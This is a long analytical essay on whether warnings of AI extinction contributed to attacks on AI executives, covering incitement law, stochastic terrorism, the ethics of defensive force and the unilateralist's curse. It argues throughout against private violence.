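A good survey would include separate questions about extinction, jobs, surveillance and local data centres, followed by questions about specific violent acts, with checks for inattention. It would also cover when people expect a disaster and whether they think peaceful action could prevent it. If urgency matters, approval of violence should be higher among people who expect extinction soon than among those who think it equally likely but distant. If any strong grievance has the same effect, people who are equally upset about losing their jobs should approve of violence as often as those who fear extinction.

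Experiments could give better evidence about causes. Researchers could show one group a warning about extinction, a second group the same warning with a realistic account of what laws and treaties could do, and a third group something unrelated. If the warning alone raised approval of violence and the added account lowered it, much of the effect would come from the belief that peaceful means have failed. Surveying the same people every year would help show whether fear of AI comes before approval of violence or after it.

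Neither method can explain attacks, because a survey of a few thousand people will probably not include any attackers. To explain attacks, researchers would need to compare attackers with peaceful people who had the same beliefs and used the same forums. Comparing them with the general public would mostly show that people who attack AI companies dislike AI, which is already obvious. Because there have been so few attacks over AI, researchers would also have to include people who killed for other urgent causes, such as opposition to abortion, and check whether those who saw a deadline approaching were more likely to act.

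## Are warnings of extinction to blame for the attacks?

Within days of the firebombing at Sam Altman's home, supporters of the AI industry blamed people who warn about extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*). He also called the attack the "logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes that remark and one from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism. She read the Discord posts of the accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential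 risk' rhetoric".

OpenAI's leaders were less sweeping. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* that Lehane criticised two extremes: people who promise everyone a life of leisure in a beachside home, and "the doomers", who he said have a dark view of humanity.

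Hours after the attack, Altman posted a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). His first complaint, in the same post, was about a recent New Yorker investigation into his honesty. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words, though he later said he regretted his choice of words. In the post he also wrote that fear of AI "is justified", welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

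Altman and Lehane asked critics to speak more carefully, which critics could do while still warning of extinction. Others wanted the warnings to stop. The commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence. Someone who believes that AI could end humanity can meet that objection only by not saying so.

### The replies

Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected that it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and to suggest that they shouldn't express their concerns. Duffy reports that Wolfe changed his impression of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full, because Lehane had accepted that people have legitimate reasons to question AI. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told reporters that blaming the AI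 safety community was inappropriate. But he also said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalisation takes constant work.

A more common reply was that AI executives had been issuing the same warnings for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk talked about "summoning the demon" in 2014. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that these warnings were as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction. Abrams, who thinks apocalyptic rhetoric may be making violence worse, takes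 most of her examples from industry leaders.

The accused man seems to have been listening to the executives. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece attacking doom rhetoric, reports that his alleged document cites Amodei's prediction that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Campaigners may still share the blame, since he may also have absorbed their warnings, but these citations make it hard to blame them and excuse the executives.

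By September the warnings were coming from even closer to the industry. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* describes how his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advises Donald Trump on AI, had accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would protect it from competitors. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI published Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which calls for mandatory national safety requirements.

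Executives may do more harm than campaigners when they call changes such as mass unemployment inevitable. In The National, Veilleux-Lepage partly blamed this kind of talk for making some people desperate. A campaigner's warning implies that someone could still prevent the disaster, but an executive who describes mass unemployment as certain suggests that listeners can do nothing about it.

Wright makes a related argument about political influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many attempts to regulate AI. Wright sees no reason to blame the attack more on Yudkowsky's arguments than on the perception that rich people are keeping such arguments from a fair hearing. The argument fits the idea that people turn to violence when peaceful methods seem hopeless, but it is as speculative as Krishnan's accusation, because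 Wright offers no evidence that Moreno-Gama had followed the lobbying.

### Did the warnings cause the attacks?

Wright separates legal, causal and moral responsibility, which most of the accusers treated as the same thing. A magazine that prints true and important facts about an executive might help cause an attack on him without breaking any law or doing anything wrong.

Extinction warnings probably had nothing to do with the Indianapolis shooting, where the note was about data centres, or with much of the hostility towards local officials. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against these officials over AI policy or data centres. People who live next to a planned data centre have complaints about noise and electricity bills that don't depend on views about superintelligence.

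If prosecutors have described the document fairly, the warnings probably contributed to the attack on Altman's home, though they may explain only the choice of target. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares the fear of extinction, points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows whether PauseAI's rhetoric affected the suspect or whether his existing fears drew him to its server. Stop AI says the suspect asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he learned that it would. If so, he was already thinking about violence, and that forum didn't encourage him.

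Most Americans share this fear to some degree, and only one known attack seems to have come from it, so any single book or speech probably made very little difference.

### What American law counts as incitement

Krishnan's word "incite" also has a legal meaning, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, after he told a filmed rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. The court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only when the speech is aimed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

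A warning such as "If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will probably die" is a forecast. It doesn't ask anyone to do anything, so it isn't incitement, even if it is wrong and even if a listener later attacks someone because of it.

The second is "The people who run AI companies are no better than murderers." This is much more hostile and is about particular people. But it doesn't urge anyone to commit a crime, so the law protects it too. A libel claim would probably fail, because readers would take the comparison as an insult, not as a factual claim that the executives had killed someone.

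The third sentence, "People should attack the heads of AI companies", urges a crime, but it might still be legal if someone posted it online to nobody in particular. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a protester who had said that the crowd would take the street "later", because at worst he was advocating lawbreaking at some indefinite time. If a speaker shouted the third sentence at an angry crowd outside an executive's house, a court would probably call it incitement. Asking a particular person to carry out an attack can also be criminal solicitation, and a message that frightens its target can be a criminal threat.

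The delay between speech and violence matters in civil cases too. In 1966 Charles Evers, a civil rights leader in Mississippi, told supporters of a boycott that "we're gonna break your damn neck" if they used the boycotted shops. The shop owners sued, but in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled that his speeches were protected, partly because the violence had happened weeks or months later. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server about two years before the firebombing, so anyone suing over what he read there would have an even harder case, and would also have to find a message that urged violence.

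Other countries protect less speech. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that people are likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends this or is reckless about it. The act doesn't require the attack to be imminent, so the third sentence could be illegal there even if it were posted to nobody in particular. The forecast would be legal in both countries.

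### Stochastic terrorism

Some people think speech can be dangerous in a way that *Brandenburg* does not cover. In 2011 an anonymous blogger popularised the term "stochastic terrorism" for the use of mass communication to provoke attacks that are statistically predictable, though no individual attack is. If ten million people hear that a man is a monster who must be stopped, it may be likely that one of them will attack him, although nobody can predict who or when. A standard example is the Fox News host Bill O'Reilly, who repeatedly called the abortion doctor George Tiller "Tiller the baby killer" before Scott Roeder murdered Tiller.

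The idea is right that a speaker with a huge audience has to think about its least stable members, since a remark that is harmless at a dinner table may not be harmless on television. But the term is easy to abuse. Mowshowitz quotes a writer called Tenobrus, who calls it "unfalsifiable" and says that Democrats and Republicans have both used it to blame violence on their opponents' ordinary speech. The accuser can treat any attack that follows a speech as proof and, if none follows, say that the speaker was lucky.

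Nearly any alarming statement could be blamed for violence. A scientist who says that an oil company's emissions will kill millions might provoke someone, and so might a reporter who shows that a drug company hid deaths. The same accusation could be made against people who want AI to go faster, some of whom call anyone who delays AI a murderer because AI might cure diseases. The AI critic Gary Marcus said in April that an investor had called for violence against him.

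Someone answered Tenobrus with "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", the words Henry II is said to have spoken before four of his knights killed Thomas Becket in 1170. Tenobrus replied that this was plain incitement. In the legend, though, Henry never told anyone to kill Becket. His words were dangerous because he was a king complaining about one man to armed followers who wanted to please him. Accusations of stochastic terrorism would be fairer if they required features such as a named target and an audience that might take the words as a request. An extinction forecast in a bookshop has neither, while a post calling a particular executive a mass murderer has at least a named target.

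### Kalmoe's experiments on violent metaphors

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe tested whether milder language can affect support for violence. *Fueling the Fire* (2014) describes three experiments he ran before the 2010 US midterm elections, two of them with nationally representative samples. Each participant saw one of two versions of the same political adverts, chosen at random. One version contained mild violent metaphors, such as a candidate promising to "fight" for people, and the other used neutral words. Kalmoe then asked participants how far they agreed with statements supporting violence against political leaders.

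In all three experiments, the violent metaphors greatly increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. Less aggressive people did not respond the same way. A politician who looked only at the average voter could therefore conclude that the language was harmless and miss its effect on the people most likely to be dangerous.

Because Kalmoe assigned the adverts at random, his results are better evidence of cause than a survey showing that fearful people approve of violence. Inattentive participants should have been about equally common in both groups, so they can't easily explain the difference. But he measured approval soon after participants saw the adverts. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and approval rarely leads to action.

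His experiments also changed only the metaphors in a political message that was otherwise the same for everyone. The results therefore support asking a campaigner to drop the word "fight", but they provide very little evidence on whether hearing a forecast that AI could kill everyone makes anyone violent.

### What does a sincere speaker owe?

If an engineer believes that a dam may burst and drown a town, she should tell the town, even if there is a small chance that someone will respond by attacking the dam's owner. Thousands of people could die if she says nothing, and they can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. She should also check her calculations, explain how sure she is and tell people where to go. She doesn't need to call the owner a murderer, because that won't help anyone escape.

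AI pessimists are in a similar position, except that their calculations are much harder to check. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that the public has accepted estimates like Hubinger's on the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", but that is another expert's opinion, not a measurement. Someone who sincerely believes an estimate isn't lying, but may still be careless. Doubt about the estimates is a reason to debate them in public, though, and people can't do that unless they are allowed to mention them.

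Wright is too generous in saying that speakers aren't morally responsible when listeners do things the speakers neither supported nor meant to encourage. A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they didn't intend, because the deaths were foreseeable. The comparison is imperfect, since a drunk driver kills people directly, while an attacker makes his own decision after hearing a speech. Drunk driving also does no good that could justify the risk. But the comparison shows that good intentions aren't always enough to avoid blame. A speaker deserves some blame for taking a foreseeable risk that added nothing to the message. Wright seems to accept something similar, since he also says that some legal speech deserves moral condemnation for making violence more likely.

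By this standard, publishing the forecast is defensible, but the San Francisco Standard should not have published Altman's address. It printed the address, with a photograph of the outside of the house, in a report about a suspected second attack there. Readers could have understood the story without either.

### Four norms for talking about extreme risk

Avoiding the language of war is probably the easiest change. Kalmoe's experiments give it some support, and a campaigner who writes "work to stop" instead of "fight" loses almost nothing. Executives could do the same. Altman, for example, has compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. But an absolute rule would go too far. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding ways to break into software, and Mowshowitz defends calling it a "weapon of mass destruction" if the speaker believes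 it. That is a claim about what the model can do, and people should be free to make or dispute it.

Criticising decisions rather than people is harder. Mowshowitz wants campaigners to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", even when they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He would still let them say that building superintelligence will kill everyone, because that describes cause and effect. His distinction works well for insults but less well for questions of character, which matter when one person controls a dangerous technology. The New Yorker's reporting on whether Altman is honest was personal, but it was useful to anyone deciding how much to trust OpenAI. A better rule would allow evidence-based criticism of a person's conduct but not abuse.

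A warning could end with a peaceful action, such as supporting a bill or attending a meeting. This would address the belief that peaceful methods have failed, which seems one of the likelier routes from fear to violence. But such an appeal can be badly worded. After the attack, PauseAI described itself as the peaceful path and said such events showed why the world needs a thriving pause movement. Mowshowitz, who believes the group sincerely opposes violence, thought this risked inflaming the situation. A hostile reader could take it to mean that more violence will follow unless people support the group. The action also has to be one that could work. Platformer notes that OpenAI urged people to trust the democratic process after lobbying against a Californian AI safety bill. People who watch companies defeat such bills may not be reassured by the suggestion that they write to their representative.

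Speakers should also say how confident they are, without pretending to be less worried than they are. Abrams asks for a narrative based on "facts and not fear", but some of the disputed claims would be frightening if true. Yudkowsky and Soares gave their book an unhedged title because they are close to certain, and a softer one would have misled readers about their view. Dates need particular care, since a deadline can make patient political work look pointless. In a trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, someone describes knowing people who work on AI risk and "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Viewers learn that some people are terrified, but not how many experts disagree with them or why. Hedging offers only limited protection against violence, however. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly, which left a 75% chance that they would not, and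 Moreno-Gama's alleged document cites the 25% figure anyway.

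## If AI might kill everyone, is violence against its makers justified?

Some people think that anyone who believes AI could kill everyone ought to support attacks on AI companies. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI development gravely threatens everyone's life.
2. People may use force to prevent grave harm to themselves or others.
3. An attack on the people building AI would reduce the threat.
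4. Nothing milder would reduce it as much.

If all of these are true, an attack seems permissible.

A would-be attacker uses the argument to justify himself. Daniel Moreno-Gama reasoned in roughly this way, if prosecutors have described his document fairly. Critics of AI pessimism use the argument in reverse, saying that pessimists can't really believe AI will kill everyone because they reject violence. Mowshowitz collected examples of this criticism after the attack on Sam Altman's home. One critic, João Camargo, wrote that it "is not coherent" to think both that Altman will cause human extinction and that no one may stop him by force.

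Many people reject the first premise, but AI pessimists accept it, so it is fairer to grant it and examine the rest of the argument. The second premise is true only under certain conditions. Philosophers who write about defensive harm generally say that the force must be necessary and proportionate, and that the target must be liable, meaning that they have lost their usual protection against harm through their own conduct. The law often also requires the threat to be imminent, and many philosophers require the force to have a reasonable chance of working.

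### Are AI executives liable to attack?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose book *Killing in War* (2009) shaped much of this debate, argues that people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat are liable to defensive force, even if they intend no harm. In his best-known example, a careful driver's well-maintained car veers out of control towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because she, unlike the pedestrian, chose an activity that she knew could endanger others.

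An AI pessimist could say that AI executives are more responsible than the driver. Several have said publicly that their technology might cause a catastrophe, and they still build it. Some executives reply that more reckless people would build it if they stopped. That may reduce their blame, but on McMahan's account it doesn't clearly remove their responsibility. The case against violence shouldn't depend on the executives being innocent.

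Stopping the driver's car would save the pedestrian, but an AI executive contributes to a danger that also depends on investors, chip makers, researchers, rival companies and the governments that allow the work. If any contribution made a person liable to attack, everyone who pays for a chatbot subscription would be liable.

McMahan also distinguishes liability from desert. Someone might deserve punishment even if it did no good, but people are liable to defensive harm only if harming them helps to avert the threat. If shooting an executive would make nobody safer, on this view he isn't liable to be shot, however reckless he has been. Other philosophers would say he is liable but shooting him is wrong because it is pointless. On either view, justifying the attack requires the third premise.

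Attacks also endanger people who aren't liable at all. Altman lives with his husband and their small child, and one of the attempted murder charges against Moreno-Gama concerns a security guard. An attacker who damaged only equipment might avoid this objection but would still have to show that the damage was necessary and would help.

### Imminence and necessity

The usual reason for requiring an imminent threat is that people with more time can call the police or leave. Imminence is therefore a rough test of whether force is necessary, and it has exceptions. A prisoner whose kidnapper plans to kill her next week may fight him tonight if she won't get another chance. An AI pessimist can make a similar argument, because it may be impossible to stop a superintelligence once it exists.

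This is a good reason for governments to act early but a poor one for a private attack. The prisoner is alone with her kidnapper, whereas thousands of other people, including legislators, judges, voters and the developers themselves, will make decisions before a superintelligence could be built. Any of those decisions might change the outcome.

Would-be attackers often say that peaceful methods have failed, much as Kaczynski claimed that reform was impossible. But the failure of peaceful methods doesn't make violence more effective. To show that an attack is necessary, they would have to show that it would work better than the best peaceful option, after accounting for any damage it does to that option.

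Violence could seriously set back efforts to prevent an AI disaster. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post written for readers who already expect disaster, argues that China's government would probably stop dealing with any movement it associated with private violence, which could rule out a treaty. Companies might also cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security risks. The post offers no data for these predictions. Still, a failed attack may take other options away from everyone, whereas campaigners can try something else after a failed petition.

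### Do enormous stakes change the answer?

If killing one person would really save eight billion, hardly anyone would call it disproportionate. Someone who multiplies stakes by probabilities may also conclude that almost any attack is worth trying, because even a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives on average.

But the stakes multiply the bad effects too. Suppose the same attack, perhaps by wrecking a treaty, also has a two-in-a-million chance of causing an extinction that people would otherwise have avoided. That is an average loss of 16,000 lives, which makes the attack a terrible idea by the attacker's own arithmetic. As Nate Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, put it, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Large stakes give no reason to attack until the attacker knows whether an attack raises or lowers the risk.

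Three days after the firebombing, Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) that an attack wouldn't lower the risk. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere, so a ban has to work everywhere. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. If a researcher died just before making the next advance, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Blocking a single coal power station keeps some carbon out of the air, but in his view stopping 5% of AI research would save no one and would only slightly delay everyone's death.

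He gives too little attention to the delay an attack might cause. Many campaigners want a pause because they think it would give researchers time to make progress on alignment, or governments time to agree on a treaty. An attacker could say that his attack helps gain some of that time. He would then need evidence that attacks delay a technology, and that people would use the time as well after an attack as they would without one.

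Yudkowsky also compares attackers to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies won't help, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. One commenter replied that attackers wouldn't recognise themselves in this, because Altman is involved in AI, whereas puppies have nothing to do with cancer, and suggested imagining a parent who kills smokers instead. That comparison is better, because smoking causes cancer but killing smokers wouldn't treat the child. Similarly, an attacker may be right that Altman is part of the problem but wrong that removing him would solve any of it.

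Some philosophers deny that defensive force needs a chance of success to be justified. Daniel Statman has argued that victims who can't save themselves may still fight to defend their honour, as Jews did in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943. This argument is hard to apply to AI. The Warsaw fighters were resisting men who had come to murder them, whereas AI developers aren't trying to kill anyone. The fighters also had no prospect of a treaty that violence could ruin. An attacker who believes AI catastrophe can still be avoided would be risking everyone else's chance of survival for a symbolic act.

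### Why not trust your own judgement?

Someone might consider all this and still think that an attack would help. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written long before the recent attacks, argues that people should distrust such conclusions because they run on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries may sincerely believe that they are seizing power for everyone's benefit and then use it for their own, because evolution favoured ancestors who behaved that way. They don't notice the bias, and it just seems true to them that the group would be better off with them in charge.

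Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule that, for the sake of the group, people should not commit murder even when it would benefit the group. This sounds contradictory, but an exception for murders that really would help would defeat the purpose, since everyone tempted to break the rule thinks their own case qualifies. He thinks people who follow such rules do less harm than people who decide case by case, but he does not claim that the rules are right in themselves.

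In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that some kinds of action have a history of going disastrously wrong for reasons that never occurred to the people who chose them. He argues that redoing the calculation with both problems included doesn't solve them, because the same unreliable mind would be doing the new calculation.

The idea of corrupted hardware doesn't fit every attacker neatly. Yudkowsky's main example is someone who gains power, and an attacker who expects decades in prison gains none. But attackers can want other things, such as admiration, a sense of purpose or, in Kaczynski's case, revenge. The point about unforeseen disasters applies whatever the attacker wants.

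The idea fits AI executives rather well. A founder who decides that humanity will be safer if his own company builds superintelligence first has reached a conclusion that could make him very rich and powerful. That is a reason to give outsiders control over what he does, but it doesn't make a firebomber's judgement any more reliable.

Yudkowsky is troubled by one case from the Second World War. Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, and 18 people died, most of them Norwegian civilians. One saboteur, Knut Haukelid, lied to a friendly watchman and decided not to warn him. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it", and he doubts that any rule should hold in every possible situation. But the case gives a lone attacker little support. Haukelid was a soldier whose commanders had approved the operation. And, as Yudkowsky points out, Germany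 very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, so even these saboteurs may have killed people without preventing one.

Rule consequentialism generalizes this way of thinking. It holds that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule might let people attack anyone whose lawful work they sincerely believe will cause mass death, but AI pessimists wouldn't be the only ones to use it. Under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter described someone who thinks that only advanced AI can stop people dying of old age. Such a person might see a 30-year ban on AI as "mass murder", with between 1.9 and 3.8 billion victims. The rule would then permit that person to attack Yudkowsky.

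Someone trying to justify an attack might still appeal to rule consequentialism. Brad Hooker, one of its main defenders, includes a rule that people should prevent disasters even when this means breaking other rules. But that rule would justify an attack only if it would actually prevent the disaster. Hooker also judges rules by what would happen if ordinary, fallible people accepted them, and some of those people would be wrong about which acts prevent disasters.

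### The unilateralist's curse

Letting individuals decide for themselves becomes more dangerous as their number grows, even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a case in which several people could each do something that would affect everybody. Each person estimates whether it would do more good than harm, with some random error. If any one of them can act alone, the outcome depends on the person with the most favourable estimate, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

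In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few could do little harm, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose 100 people are each considering an attack that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all 100 judge correctly is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 87%. With 300 people, it rises above 99%. In general, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

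The chance of an attack is lower than 87%, because hardly anyone who approves of violence goes on to commit it. Real people's errors also aren't independent, since AI pessimists read many of the same books and forums. Shared errors make it less likely that anyone will be wrong, but if one person is wrong, others probably will be too. The example still shows that a group of very reliable people can be dangerous if any member can act alone.

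Group decisions can greatly reduce the danger. If five people with the same 2% error rate decided by majority vote, and their errors were independent, they would wrongly approve the attack less than once in 10,000 votes. Real committees do worse because their members hear the same briefings and influence one another, but more than one member must still agree.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the benefit looks larger than the typical size of their errors, not just larger than zero. Since few people can do such calculations reliably, the three authors also suggest simpler habits, such as deferring to the law or imagining how a vote among everyone able to act would go. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A pessimist could still believe that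 an attack would help but refrain because nearly everyone who shares the fear of extinction has concluded that it wouldn't.

AI companies are in a similar situation. If several of them could build a superintelligence, the decision may fall to whichever company most underestimates the danger. National laws might only move the problem, because the country that most favours the technology could allow what others ban. So the curse supports a treaty on AI at least as strongly as it counts against private attacks.

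The main objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done badly if people had always followed it, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them mainly on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. Both replies are reasonable, but neither proves that dissent has done more harm than good.

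Ellsberg's example does little to justify an attack, though. He gave the public information it could use to make up its own mind, and he surrendered to the authorities and stood trial. Someone who kills an executive makes the decision for everyone and can't undo the killing if he was wrong.

### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Yudkowsky's critics often point out that he has supported violence himself. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces his statement that governments should track every specialised chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed countries should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz told him that "your views justify violence of any kind".

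In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replies that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn what the law forbids and stay safe by obeying it. Under the treaty he proposes, the owner of an illegal data centre would know the rule, receive warnings and have the chance to shut it down. Altman could follow no rule that would reliably protect him from a stranger who had decided to burn his house.

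The two kinds of force would also have different effects. Yudkowsky imagines an airstrike protecting a ban that already works. If every other large data centre were under international supervision, destroying the one that wasn't could remove the threat. A private attacker today would leave the other data centres running. So the airstrike could meet the condition that force must help, but the firebomb does not.

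Several critics still find the distinction unconvincing. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante attacks but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld rules the king was breaking, and that some governments are as capricious as any vigilante. It's true that acting for a state doesn't by itself make violence just. But Parliament was a representative body that debated in public and claimed to enforce known laws, and a man acting on his own list of names has nothing comparable.

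The commenter also wrote that people with no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves, and that nobody should hope they will all hold back. But Americans who fear AI can turn to the courts and elections.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that Yudkowsky's proposal would allow attacks on countries that had never signed the treaty. Treaties normally bind only the states that join them, so such an attack might be illegal. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said was necessary to stop Iraq from building a bomb. Yudkowsky's word "lawful" is therefore too generous for this part of his proposal, unless the Security Council approved the strike or the attacking states had a good claim to self-defence.

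Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than a nuclear war that his own policy might cause. His 2026 essay considers an unmonitored data centre in North Korea and says he doesn't think the country would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but this is a guess about a government that is hard to predict. A strike with a serious chance of starting a nuclear war would be proportionate only if the data centre were at least as dangerous as he believes.

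State force therefore has to meet the same conditions as any other defensive force, and the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed might not always meet them. When a state acts with public authority, it also gives a warning and a chance to comply, and more than one person has to make the decision. Someone can support state force on these terms, and even the airstrikes, without accepting that any private individual may attack.

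### Does rejecting violence prove insincerity?

The critics who accuse pessimists of insincerity are right that behaviour can be evidence of belief. If someone says the house is on fire and then goes back to bed, his family may reasonably doubt him. But his refusal to shoot the neighbour who started the fire would be a reason to doubt him only if shooting the neighbour were permissible and would put the fire out.

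Many opponents of abortion believe that American doctors kill about a million innocent people a year, but most of them still reject attacks on those doctors. The National Right to Life Committee, one of their largest organisations, condemned Scott Roeder's murder of George Tiller. Opponents who reject violence may think that private killing is always wrong, that courts and legislatures are the proper route, or that murders would turn the public against them. Even someone who disagrees with them about abortion can see that they are sincere. Roeder was sincere too, so people who sincerely hold the same belief can disagree about whether violence is justified.

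Opponents of abortion arguably have more reason than AI pessimists to think that an attack would achieve something. Yudkowsky notes that a state that bans abortion might prevent a thousand abortions a year, which supporters of the ban would count as a solid success even if no other state acted. Similarly, someone who closed a single clinic by force might believe he had saved particular lives. Closing one AI company would save nobody if its competitors built the same system. So if rejecting violence doesn't prove that opponents of abortion are insincere, it is even weaker evidence that AI pessimists are.

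Some supporters of abortion rights make the same accusation against opponents of abortion, so the comparison won't persuade everyone. But it shows that the same reasoning would make many other peaceful people insincere. People in the 1940s who expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually destroy their cities did not attack the owners of uranium mines, as Yudkowsky observes, and nobody now concludes that they weren't really afraid.

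Peaceful sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. Some AI pessimists have left well-paid jobs, accepted arrest or gone on hunger strike. *You Can't Trust Violence* (2026) accuses AI companies of "recklessly and criminally endangering all of us", but its author phoned AI companies to warn their security teams when Sam Kirchner disappeared in 2025 after the reported threats against OpenAI. It would be strange to call that cowardice or a lack of conviction.

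When pessimists call violence ineffective, some critics reply that they must be willing to use it whenever it would work. Mowshowitz answers that people stress effectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that murder is immoral. He is right that omitting the moral point doesn't show a willingness to use violence. But if pessimists argue only from effectiveness, they give no other reason to reject violence to a reader who thinks it would work.

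Yudkowsky suspects that some of the taunting is deliberate. He argues that if the people doing it thought violence would hurt the AI industry, they would be afraid to provoke it, so they must expect it to hurt the AI safety movement. This may be true of a few of them. Most are probably trying to win an argument and don't expect anyone to act, so their taunts are careless but are not much evidence of what violence would do.

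### If extinction were nearly certain

If AI will almost certainly kill everyone on the present course, the attacker's case becomes stronger in some respects. Proportionality is hardly an obstacle if an attack would help. Imminence matters less, because waiting for the last moment would be foolish. It would also be harder to deny that executives who knew the danger were responsible for it, although their families and guards would still be innocent.

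Being sure that AI will kill everyone doesn't answer the objection that an attack wouldn't help. A person can be 99% sure of extinction and still have no idea whether killing an executive would make it more or less likely. The argument from the unilateralist's curse also holds, because the 100 people in the example could all be right about extinction and wrong about whether the attack would help.

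Humanity also still has something to lose when extinction is nearly certain. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives the example of a seemingly trivial rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99%, which halves humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 1%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives. An attacker should therefore worry more about ruining the remaining chance as the situation gets more desperate. If extinction were certain whatever anyone did, an attack would only add to the deaths.

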